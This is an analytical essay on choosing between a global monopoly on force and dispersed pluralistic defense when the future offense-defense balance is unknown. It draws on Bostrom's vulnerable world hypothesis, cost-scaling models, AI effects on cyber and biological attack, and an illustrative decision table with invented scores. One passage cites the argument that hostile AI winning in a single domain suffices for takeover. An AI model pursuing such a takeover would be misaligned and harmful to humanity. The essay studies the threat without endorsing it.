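# Choosing between centralized and pluralistic security by minimax regret, satisficing and robust decision-making

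## What the choice is and why its key parameter is unknown

A civilization with very powerful technology has to protect itself from anyone who might use that technology for mass destruction. It can organize this protection in two broad ways. Under *centralized security*, one authority holds decisive force worldwide and prevents anyone else from acquiring it. Under *pluralistic security*, many independent actors keep their own defenses and check one another, with no authority above them.

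Which arrangement works better depends heavily on whether advanced technology favors attackers or defenders, and nobody knows that yet. Decision theorists have developed several ways to choose without relying on a single probability. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough. Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND Corporation, tests options in many simulated futures to find where each one fails.

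### The two architectures

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an example of centralized security called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone on Earth wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the feed in real time. If a wearer seems to be building a weapon, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would take less than 1 percent of world output.

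The Panopticon deals with individuals. A world body could deal with states by forbidding them all to hold certain weapons, inspecting them, and perhaps keeping its own arsenal in case one cheats. Together, the two come close to centralized security. For Bostrom's purposes, the authority could be a single superpower instead of a world parliament, provided it could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency.

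Under pluralistic security, the same planet would hold hundreds of governments and other powers, each defending itself. One city filters its air and monitors its sewage for new pathogens. Another keeps drones to bring down attacking drones. Several states keep missiles on submarines so that they can retaliate if attacked. The later Cold War is a partial precedent. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate, and many nuclear strategists credit those forces with keeping the standoff stable. Today's world, with nine nuclear-armed states, is much closer to pluralistic security than to centralized security.

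### The mature offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how hard attack is relative to defense. Scholars measure it in several rival ways, but the *mature* balance, the balance once technology has stopped changing much, is the one that matters for a lasting choice of architecture. Bostrom defines technological maturity as the point where economic productivity and control over nature are near the feasible maximum.

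The distinction between the mature balance and today's matters because some dangers pass. A new pathogen might be unstoppable for ten years but only a nuisance once effective vaccines are available, which would call for temporary precautions. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers a destructive method and closes when protection against it becomes affordable. If no protection is possible and the destructive knowledge persists, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

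The range has two extremes, both defined at maturity. In an *offense-dominant world*, a small attacker can do damage that defenders cannot prevent or contain. In a *defense-dominant world*, defenders can stop or contain attacks and can bear the burden of doing so.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Because people can't un-invent a technology, a single black ball would be enough to do this.

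Bostrom's main example is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that some glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could try to keep the secret, but to persuade colleagues to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread it. The government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess the reason. Foreign scientists would find the method on their own. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the authorities ban glass and seize batteries after the first few cities are destroyed, and enforce the ban with informers, house raids and on-the-spot executions. In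 the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

The hypothesis generalizes from this case. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

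- States cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups who set out to do things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Most people pursue their own interest to a large degree, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

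He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade.

Even a small residual matters when many people have access to a weapon. Suppose each of them has an independent probability *p* of using it. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 63 percent for a million people and more than 99 percent for five million. Threats of punishment do little to deter people in the residual, because they accept the harm to themselves. Bostrom thinks that even halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since a new weapon might let each user kill a million people or a billion, and in the second case a single user would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

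"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. He describes three other types:

- **Type-2a ("safe first strike").** Powerful actors have both the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to do it. Had missile submarines been easy to track and launches hard to detect, each side in the Cold War might have concluded that it had to strike first.
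- **Type-2b ("worse global warming").** A great many actors each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation.
- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets").** A technology carries a hidden risk and destroys civilization by accident, as when a physics experiment turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead, believing the benefits outweighed the costs.

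Only Type-1 closely matches the offense-dominant world. Type-2a also gives attackers an advantage, but only among a few great powers. Type-2b and Type-0 need no attacker, so a world could be defense-dominant and still be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. Evidence for his hypothesis is therefore not necessarily evidence that attackers will have the advantage.

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He rejects the first two as general solutions. Stopping all invention is hardly realistic and would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as a catastrophe in itself. Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones gives people more time, but it cannot help if destruction still has the advantage over protection once the technologies mature. Changing motives fails as a general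 solution because of the arithmetic above.

That leaves policing and governance. Policing, through close monitoring of individuals, addresses Type-1 but does little about Type-2a, where the states themselves are the danger. Type-2a requires governance, in the form of a global institution that can make states comply. Some cases need both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declines to monitor its citizens endangers everybody else. Bostrom does not think the world could safely wait for the danger to appear, because international agreements can take decades, while the time between a dangerous discovery and its first use might be hours or days.

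All of this depends on the hypothesis being true. Bostrom regards that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He does not say whether surveillance and world government would be desirable on balance.

The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, written with advanced AI in mind, goes further and treats offense dominance as the likely outcome. It argues that attackers can always pick the weakest point. Launching two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several, and a missile shield worth hundreds of billions of dollars can't stop a bomb in a shipping container. Success in one domain also need not carry over to the next. Measures that contain ordinary outbreaks might fail against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. This last point is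 strong, because pluralistic security fails if even one cheap weapon lacks an adequate defense. But the post picks examples that suit the attacker and estimates no costs, so it shows how much a defense-dominant world would require without showing that such a world is unattainable.

### The opposite case

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the rough converse of that hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that civilization is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own extinction near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life and has come to doubt it. He also thinks people who disagree about the two hypotheses will reach very different conclusions about how the world should be governed.

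Suppose the friendly view is right, and specifically that defenders have the advantage at maturity. A monopoly on force then adds little safety, since people could have stopped most attacks without it, but its dangers remain. Bostrom himself warns that despots could use the new means of control to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Even a surveillance system on standby carries some of this risk, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, but leaves open how well this would work in practice.

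Technological maturity makes the problem worse. A tyranny with a monopoly on decisive force would have none of the foreign rivals that tyrannies face today, and once technology has stopped changing, there would be few of the new inventions that sometimes upset tyrannies now. The danger is therefore that a tyranny would be permanent, regardless of how bad one thinks it would be.

One reply to *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* claims that ordinary people have political rights because they can threaten the powerful, and that democracy arose because firearms let a peasant kill a knight. In North Korea, by contrast, the government can threaten outsiders and the citizens can threaten nobody. The commenter therefore welcomes cheap offensive weapons, assuming that small groups will be able to harm the strongest powers but never defeat them. That assumption offers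 little reassurance, because someone could release a pathogen that kills billions without defeating an army. The commenter's history is also only a sketch. Still, the loss of leverage over one's rulers is a disadvantage of centralized security in either world.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see any data series in which small groups become more destructive over time. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. This is a fair answer to people who claim that the trend is already visible, but it is much weaker evidence about maturity, because a discovery like "easy nukes" could arrive without a preceding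 trend.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa sorted decisions by what the chooser knows. Under *certainty*, the chooser knows what each option will lead to. Under *risk*, each option can lead to several outcomes and the chooser knows the probability of each, as at a roulette table. Under *uncertainty*, the chooser does not know the probabilities.

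Later writers found this too coarse. In *Defining uncertainty*, Warren Walker and colleagues (2003) tried to organize the many competing typologies. In *Deep uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel (2013) distinguish five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the mature balance, using invented examples.

| Level | What the chooser knows | What someone at this level might say |
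|---|---|---|
| 1 | The future is clear enough | Defenders will have the advantage, near enough |
| 2 | Several futures, with probabilities | 30 percent offense-dominant, 70 percent defense-dominant |
| 3 | Several futures, in order of likelihood | Defense dominance is likelier, but no number is available |
| 4 | Several futures, in no agreed order | Either could happen, and nobody can say which is likelier |
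| 5 | Only that the knowledge is missing | The decisive technology may be one that nobody has imagined |

Walker and colleagues reserve the term *deep uncertainty* for levels 4 and 5, where people can list at least some of the possibilities but the evidence does not support a single probability for each.

The mature balance fits that description well. As Nielsen notes, nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies, and there are far too many to explore. A full list of weapons would not settle the matter either, since the danger of each depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous to a city with fire-retardant materials and a fire brigade.

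A vulnerable civilization might also not know that it is vulnerable. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could start one that spread across the sands and consumed everything in its path. (He has not done the detailed calculations.) Until then, their whole history would have given them reason to think their world was friendly.

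Expert opinion does not resolve this uncertainty. Nielsen observes that people's views on the hypothesis depend a good deal on the intuitions of their field, and that these differ greatly between economists and security specialists. Jan Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, names three sources of deep uncertainty, all of which apply here: complex systems are hard to predict, the people involved see the problem differently, and the systems keep changing. The mature balance will also become fully visible only at maturity, and by then a civilization may long since have committed to one architecture.

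A commenter on the forum post *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* objects to the category of deep uncertainty, arguing that anyone who cannot do better than equal odds should use equal odds, which are a legitimate distribution. But here that would mean using a 50-50 estimate with no evidence behind it to help decide whether to set up a world monopoly on force.

A wrong guess about whether offense or defense dominates can do serious harm either way. Pluralistic security in an offense-dominant world could let a handful of people devastate civilization, and centralized security in a defense-dominant world could bring permanent tyranny in return for protection that people could have had anyway. So the practical question is which option does acceptably in both worlds.

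## Listing the options and the possible worlds

Decision theorists usually begin with a table. The rows are the options, the columns are the ways the world might turn out, and each cell gives the outcome of that option in that world. Rules such as minimax regret work only once the table is complete. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, compares decision theory with the methods that engineers and policy analysts use for deep uncertainty, and argues that those methods help mainly with building the table. He suggests that this step accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens.

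One of Helgeson's examples is a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The researchers wanted to know whether the system needs expanding as the climate changes. They started with a standard, a 95 percent chance of meeting the city's whole demand for water in any given year, rather than with a climate forecast. They then worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the present system miss that standard. This left two possible worlds, which Helgeson labels "too dry" and "wet enough", and climate scientists had to judge the chances of only those two. The drawback is that "too dry" covers both climates in which the system is 90 percent reliable and climates in which it is 30 percent reliable.

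Dividing the future into offense-dominant worlds (O) and defense-dominant worlds (D) has the same advantage and the same price.

### The options

The table lists four options. The first is centralized security (C), in which one authority holds decisive force, meaning enough force to defeat everybody else combined. National governments, courts and police forces may continue under C, but only with weapons that the authority tolerates. Under pluralistic security (P), alliances and treaties are allowed, as long as no body can force its will on all the others.

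Under limited central control (H), a common authority controls only the few technologies that defense cannot handle, and all other power stays dispersed. H can be hard to distinguish from C, because an agency strong enough to close every illegal pathogen laboratory might be strong enough to do much else. A workable test is whether everyone else, acting together, could refuse an order beyond the agency's remit. If they could not, the arrangement is C.

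The last option is a permanent worldwide halt to dangerous technology (X). All states stop research and production in the fields that could yield weapons of mass destruction, and the halt binds the inspectors too. X is narrower than the end to all invention that Bostrom rejects, but it may not stay narrow, since the same biology yields both weapons and medicines. X also needs enforcement. If the inspectors needed decisive force, X would turn into C, so in the table X means a halt maintained by weaker inspectors, and the chance that it breaks down lowers its score. X is on the list because it partly avoids the main uncertainty, since technology never matures in the fields it covers.

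People should describe each option as real institutions would run it. Comparing an incorruptible world authority with a crowd of quarrelling states, or a peaceful balance of power with a tyranny, will always favor the idealized option. So C has to include the chance that someone captures the authority, and P has to include the chance of war between great powers.

The list is surely incomplete, and Helgeson says decision theorists have largely neglected the question of where options come from. Applied analysts repeatedly find the conditions under which an option fails, design a variant that copes with them, and redraw the table. That process can produce H, a version of P with a repair for the weapons that P cannot handle. When the list stays unfinished, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests either choosing from what is there or postponing the decision, perhaps with a temporary fix. Postponing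 favors P here, since today's world is close to P and would stay that way. Settling the list before scoring anything also matters, because some decision rules can change their recommendation when an option is added.

### What "offense-dominant" means

The traditional definition of the offense-defense balance is a cost ratio. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. At 3:1, the attacker must spend three dollars for every dollar the defender has spent. Another measure is the attacker's chance of success when both sides have similar resources. The political scientist Robert Jervis also counted the advantage of striking first, which Glaser and Kaufmann treat as a separate concept. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on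 the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds the extent of the damage, the power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as remembering thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable.

These measures can disagree about the same weapon. Suppose a cult spends $1 million on a pathogen with a 2 percent chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 100 million people, while governments spend $10 billion a year on defenses (the figures are invented). The attacker has a huge advantage when measured by cost and an advantage when measured by damage, but the defenders have the advantage when measured by chance of success. The incentive to strike first hardly applies, because the cult isn't worried that somebody else will release a pathogen before it does.

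Damage matters most for choosing an architecture, and the definition of O is based on it. To make the definition precise, a civilization has to set thresholds for damage and for the cost of defense, much as the Boston researchers did with their 95 percent. Bostrom's threshold for devastation would work for damage. The definition of D requires a bearable cost, so someone has to decide whether that means 2 percent of world output or 20. In some worlds, defenders could stop the attacks but only at a ruinous cost, and without a further rule these worlds would fit neither definition. It makes sense to count them under O, since a defense that nobody can afford will not be in place when an attack comes.

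The offense-defense balance differs from one kind of attack to another. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, which is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that a single AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another.

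A world counts as O if even one weapon crosses the line, and as D only if none does, because one unstoppable weapon is enough to destroy a civilization that can stop all the others. Averaging across fields would therefore be a mistake. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) likewise argue that if hostile AI wins in any one field that is sufficient for a takeover, good defenses elsewhere do not help. Under this rule, some O worlds have just one or two uncontrollable weapons, and H is meant for those worlds.

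The split into O and D concerns small attackers, so it also leaves out wars between great powers. An essay from The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risks, uses two imaginary rival countries to show why such wars need separate treatment. Invading the second country costs the first three times as much as the second's defense, a ratio of 3:1 that favors the defender. In the other direction the ratio is 1:6, because the first country is exposed and the second has built its forces for attack. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, so the pair leans toward offense, and each country is relatively better off attacking than defending. A ratio that favors defense in one direction is therefore not enough to make the pair stable. This danger belongs in the score for P in the decision table.

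Another weakness of the coarse split is that it omits the middle, which may be worse than either end. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a little armament is enough to deter an attack. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do less damage. In between, the states need heavy armament to keep the peace, and wars are large when they happen. The result probably does not apply to pathogens, because even a quick attack could kill a billion people. But it is a good reason to add a middle column if the worry is mainly about states.

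### How spending changes the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that a ratio of attack to defense spending like 3:1 often doesn't hold as spending grows. If $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defense, $6 million may not offset $2 million. A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the shorter one. They cite the Maginot Line, which France did not extend along its border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost. The German army exploited the gap in 1940.

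Garfinkel and Dafoe's clearest model concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them, the defender finds and fixes *D* of them, and the two searches are independent. On average the attacker is left with *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* usable flaws. If there are ten flaws, the attacker is left with an average of 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and zero when each finds all ten. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where defenders with enough troops can hold the whole front.

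The pattern appears when four conditions hold:

- Full coverage of any one weak point stops attacks there.
- With enough spending, defenders can fully cover every weak point.
- At lower spending, attackers can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does real harm if it gets through at one.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target and there is one interceptor per missile, about two of every ten missiles get through, or twenty of a hundred. The targeted ship can't withstand any more hits than before, so equal growth on both sides favors the attacker. Defenders would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Drone swarms might be different because defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel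 and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

This is some reason for optimism about a rich, mature civilization, which could cover many weak points. The zero-day model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, which is unrealistic for software today but less so once technology has nearly stopped changing. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens, an important case, for future work. Defenders may never cover them all if every new pathogen needs its own vaccine, but they might if clean indoor air stops most airborne pathogens at once.

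*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models AI in cybersecurity, shows how a defender's early advantage can shrink as the defender invests more. Its key quantity, *R*, is the effect of one more unit of the attacker's AI divided by the effect of one more unit of the defender's. When *R* is below 1, the defender gets more from an extra unit than the attacker does. But part of the harm from the attacker's AI, the "erosion" effect, is zero when the defender has no AI and grows as the defender adds more, so *R* rises with the defender's own investment. An early defensive advantage may therefore not last, but this does not refute Garfinkel and Dafoe, because *R* describes the next unit of spending and not the final outcome.

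### What AI is doing to the balance now

AI is quickly changing both attack and defense, and the effects are easiest to see in cybersecurity. Lohn collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considers how AI would affect each. The arguments include, for example, that attackers need only one success and that defenders design the networks where the conflict takes place. He lists 44 expected effects of AI and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

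Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, also consider it uncertain which side will benefit more. They report that in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. In the zero-day model, if both sides independently found that share, the attacker would be left with about 18 percent of the flaws, less than the peak of 25 percent when each side finds half. More effort by both sides would then help defenders. This is only a rough indication, because a competition differs from a working network and defenders must also fix the flaws they find.

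Some officials are more pessimistic. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. It is also unclear which side speed favors. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) notes that many tactics on both sides are already fast, and that defenders can deliberately slow things down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

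In biology the evidence is thinner and more worrying. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is still unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials holds such novices back. The Course Correct quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology but thinks future technology could shift it toward defense. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues, plausibly but without measurements, that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one, which could explain the asymmetry.

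We can infer little from this about the balance between attack and defense at technological maturity. *Increased Compute Efficiency* explains that as training AI gets cheaper, a dangerous capability spreads to smaller and smaller groups, but the largest developers meanwhile move on to something better and can use their lead for defense. If progress reaches a ceiling, the others catch up and the lead disappears. The leaders may still be able to run more copies, but otherwise the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense. At technological maturity, every field has reached such a ceiling. So if defenders are coping today because they have better AI, that success may not last.

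The opposite inference is just as weak. Chismon expects attackers to benefit because defenders cannot yet use AI freely, but this may change. A field that favors attackers at today's level of spending could favor defenders at a higher one. The present evidence better supports the view that the balance depends on who has which tools and what they are allowed to do with them. This dependence causes a problem for the decision table.

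### Worlds that depend on the choice

Standard decision models require the possible worlds to be causally and probabilistically independent of the options, as Helgeson notes. A table with one column for O and one for D may not meet this requirement, because the choice of architecture may affect the balance. The laws of physics limit what weapons are possible, but the balance also depends on which discoveries people have made, who knows about them, and what defenses exist. Corsi and colleagues likewise trace an AI system's tendency toward attack or defense to access, safeguards and social context as well as to its raw capabilities.

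Pluralistic security could make attack easier. Rivals who fear one another pay for weapons research, and their secrets leak. Each also decides how much to spend on defense, and some will spend too little. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly notes that the benefits of large-scale cyberdefense depend on whether companies invest in it. A country's defenses can even endanger the country itself. In The Course Correct's story, a country walls itself off from its neighbors, one of which has a secret stock of contagious weapons. That neighbor had never used them because it feared the disease would spread back, but with the wall in place it no longer has that fear. A single authority could avoid some of these problems by closing the weapons laboratories early and paying for good defenses everywhere.

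Centralized security could also make attack easier. An authority without rivals might let its defenses decay, or ban private defenses because they could shelter rebels. If everyone depends on the same protective system, one flaw exposes them all. Lohn notes that insiders can do great damage with little technical skill because they already have access. Under C, a few officers would have access to decisive force over the whole planet.

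Suppose that P would lead to a cheap, unstoppable weapon and that C would prevent its discovery. Then choosing P leads to O and choosing C leads to D, so we should compare P's score in the O column with C's score in the D column. But regret only compares options within a single column. We also can't assign the O column a single probability if the chance of O depends on the choice, for example if it is 50 percent under P and 10 percent under C (invented figures).

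The repair is to define each world by what the balance would be under each architecture. A glass is fragile whether or not anybody drops it, and in the same way it can be true before the choice that P would lead to offense dominance and C would not. With two architectures and two possible balances, there are four worlds:

| World | Balance under P | Balance under C | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
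| O under both | Offense | Offense | The weapon is so simple that people discover it under any regime |
| D under both | Defense | Defense | Good defenses are cheap and everyone adopts them |
| O only under P | Offense | Defense | Rivals develop a weapon that a single authority would have suppressed |
| O only under C | Defense | Offense | A single authority neglects its defenses or makes them all alike |

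The choice no longer changes which world is true, so each column can have a single probability if anyone is willing to state one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the four worlds have probabilities of 8, 48, 42 and 2 percent, in the order of the table. Offense dominance then has a probability of 50 percent under P (8 + 42) and 10 percent under C (8 + 2), the figures that would not fit into two columns.

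For this to work, the authority's success at catching people must count in C's score and not in the balance. If the balance included it too, a police force that stopped every attacker would make the world defense-dominant by definition, and C would get credit twice. The balance should describe what would happen if a small group escaped notice and attacked with the knowledge and materials available under that architecture. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, everyone eventually knows how to make the bomb, so the world is O under C even if the police catch every bomb-maker. If the authority had kept the method from being discovered, the world would be D under C.

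The two mixed worlds differ in plausibility. "O only under P" requires an authority that can suppress a discovery indefinitely, which is hard if the method is simple and the physics behind it is widely known. "O only under C" requires serious neglect, which a competent authority would avoid, but it would have to stay competent for as long as it existed.

The four worlds specify the balance only under P and C. Giving H and X their own balances would take sixteen worlds, or 81 with a middle category between offense and defense. Using four is a compromise, so the scores for H and X have to include a judgment about the balance under each of them. H needs particular care, because the person filling in the table could make it do well in both mixed worlds just by assuming that a limited authority would suppress dangerous discoveries as well as C does, while its independent neighbors kept defenses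 as varied as under P.

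## Scoring each option in each world

Each cell of the decision table contains a score from 0 to 100 for one option in one world. A score of 0 means a civilization has permanently lost nearly all its value, and 100 means it has reached the best future it could attain. The scores are invented to illustrate how the decision rules work and are not estimates.

The table has only two columns, one for worlds where offense dominates under every architecture (O) and one for worlds where defense does (D). Mixed worlds need no extra scores for C and P, because each takes its O score if offense dominates under that architecture and its D score if defense does.

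| Option | Score in O | Working | Score in D | Working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized security (C) | 45 | 75% × 60 | 55 | about 92% × 60 |
| Pluralistic security (P) | 10 | 10% × 100 | 95 | 95% × 100 |
| Limited central control (H) | 35 | about 41% × 85 | 80 | about 94% × 85 |
| Permanent halt (X) | 60 | 80% × 75 | 20 | 80% × 25 |

Each score is the chance that the civilization avoids devastation, multiplied by the value of its future if it does. In an offense-dominant world, the authority under C has a 75 percent chance of preventing devastation, and the future under its rule is worth 60, so C scores 0.75 × 60 = 45. In a defense-dominant world, fewer attacks could succeed anyway, so the chance rises to about 92 percent and the score to about 55.

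P scores the full 100 if it survives, because independent societies can try many ways of living and abandon the ones that fail. Its chance of surviving is 10 percent in O and 95 percent in D, where war between great powers is most of the remaining risk. H gives up some of that freedom, so its future is worth 85. It does well in D, but in O its limited authority may not have the mandate or the strength to suppress all the uncontrollable weapons.

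Unlike the other options, X needs a different value for its future in each world. In D, a halt gives up technologies that people could have used safely, so its future is worth only 25. In O, many of those technologies would have been too dangerous to release, so the halt gives up less and its future is worth 75. The 80 percent chance accounts for the risk that the halt breaks down and the risk of wars with weapons that states already have. It is the same in both worlds only for simplicity.

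The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses the same kind of product in *Better Futures*, where he calls the two factors Surviving and Flourishing. His rough view is that humanity has more than an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but that the future would then be less than 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2 points out of 100 (20 percent of 10). Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 (80 percent of 90).

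MacAskill would presumably find the values in the table far too high, but multiplying every score by the same number leaves the comparisons between options unchanged. Those comparisons depend on assumptions about ratios, such as that life under C is worth 60 percent as much as life under P.

He also points out that a world that needs saving is probably worse in other ways, since it is more likely to be uncoordinated or badly run. This suggests that P's value of 100 is too high in O. Correcting it would change little, because even a value of 60 would only lower P's score from 10 to 6. The same argument matters more for C. An authority has to watch people more closely in O than in D, so life under it should be worth less in O. If the value were 50 in O and 65 in D, C would score about 38 and 60 respectively.

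### Probabilities inside a world

Is it consistent to use probabilities to score the options within each world after declining to assign probabilities to the worlds themselves?

It is logically possible to know how well an option would work in each world without knowing which world we are in. A doctor may not know which of two infections a patient has, but still know from trials that a drug cures 75 percent of people with one and 92 percent of people with the other. Supposing that a world is offense-dominant also gives us something to reason from, such as how many people could make the weapon. We have much less to reason from in judging whether such a weapon is possible at all.

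But the doctor can draw on trials, whereas nobody has ever run a world authority. The value of 60 is especially uncertain because it is an average. It could come, for example, from a two in three chance of a decent authority, worth 90, and a one in three chance of a permanent tyranny, worth 0. Someone who refuses to guess the chance of offense dominance could reasonably refuse to guess these chances too. Each column would then split in two, one for a decent authority and one for a tyranny, and C's lowest score would fall from 45 to 0.

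Refusing to average over anything at all would make the table useless, because it could no longer distinguish between the options. P has a 90 percent chance of devastation in O, so splitting that column by luck would give P a 0 as well, and H and X would soon get 0s too.

The best compromise is to average where there is some basis for a number and show a range where there isn't. If C's chance of avoiding devastation in O is between 60 and 90 percent, and the value of life under C is between 40 and 85, its score in O is between 24 and 77. That range includes H's 35 and X's 60. Analysts can also move a doubtful probability out of the cells and into the columns, as with tyranny above, to see whether the choice depends on it.

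Multiplying also makes the ethical assumption that a 10 percent chance of the best future is as good as the certainty of a future worth 10. Many people would prefer the certainty when the alternative is a 90 percent chance of devastation. Those people should lower P's score in O.

### How bad is a secure monopoly on force?

Most of the dispute about C concerns the 60. Seth Herd makes an unusually optimistic case in his forum essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. He imagines one person with no rivals controlling an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. He predicts a 90 to 99 percent chance that the long-run outcome would be good or very good, and a 1 to 10 percent chance that it would be very bad.

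Herd argues that past rulers behaved badly for reasons that would no longer apply. They had to fear overthrow, which could mean torture and death for them and their families. They needed their subjects' labor, and their advisers lied to them. Under Khrushchev, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled output in later years. A ruler with a loyal ASI would be safe and well informed, and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd also thinks that most people wish others more good than ill, and that a ruler with centuries to reflect in safety would probably improve.

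Herd is right that history is a poor guide to a situation that has never occurred, but this also weakens his own case, as he partly admits. He calls the support from psychology indirect and his uncertainty large. One of his main historical examples is Russian serfdom, where he thinks nobles exploited people mostly for money and seldom out of sadism. He says everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models.

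The opposing view is that the outcome under C would depend on the whims of a few people. Herd's own list of risks includes that a basically decent ruler might make a huge moral mistake and never correct it, or might want something strange, such as a universe left empty for the sake of solitude. Other societies could refuse to go along under P, but under C the only check is the ruler's own conscience. An honest adviser helps only a ruler who wants honesty. Herd replies that the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked, but many powerful people have asked for it with little embarrassment.

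King Leopold II is a discouraging example because he ruled Belgium under a constitution while his regime brutalized the people of the Congo. Herd blames the rubber trade, which an ASI-assisted ruler would not need. That explains the motive but not why Leopold treated the two peoples so differently. The most likely reason is that the Belgians could resist him. Rulers also have to win power before they can enjoy it safely, and Herd accepts that the struggle favors bad people and makes them worse.

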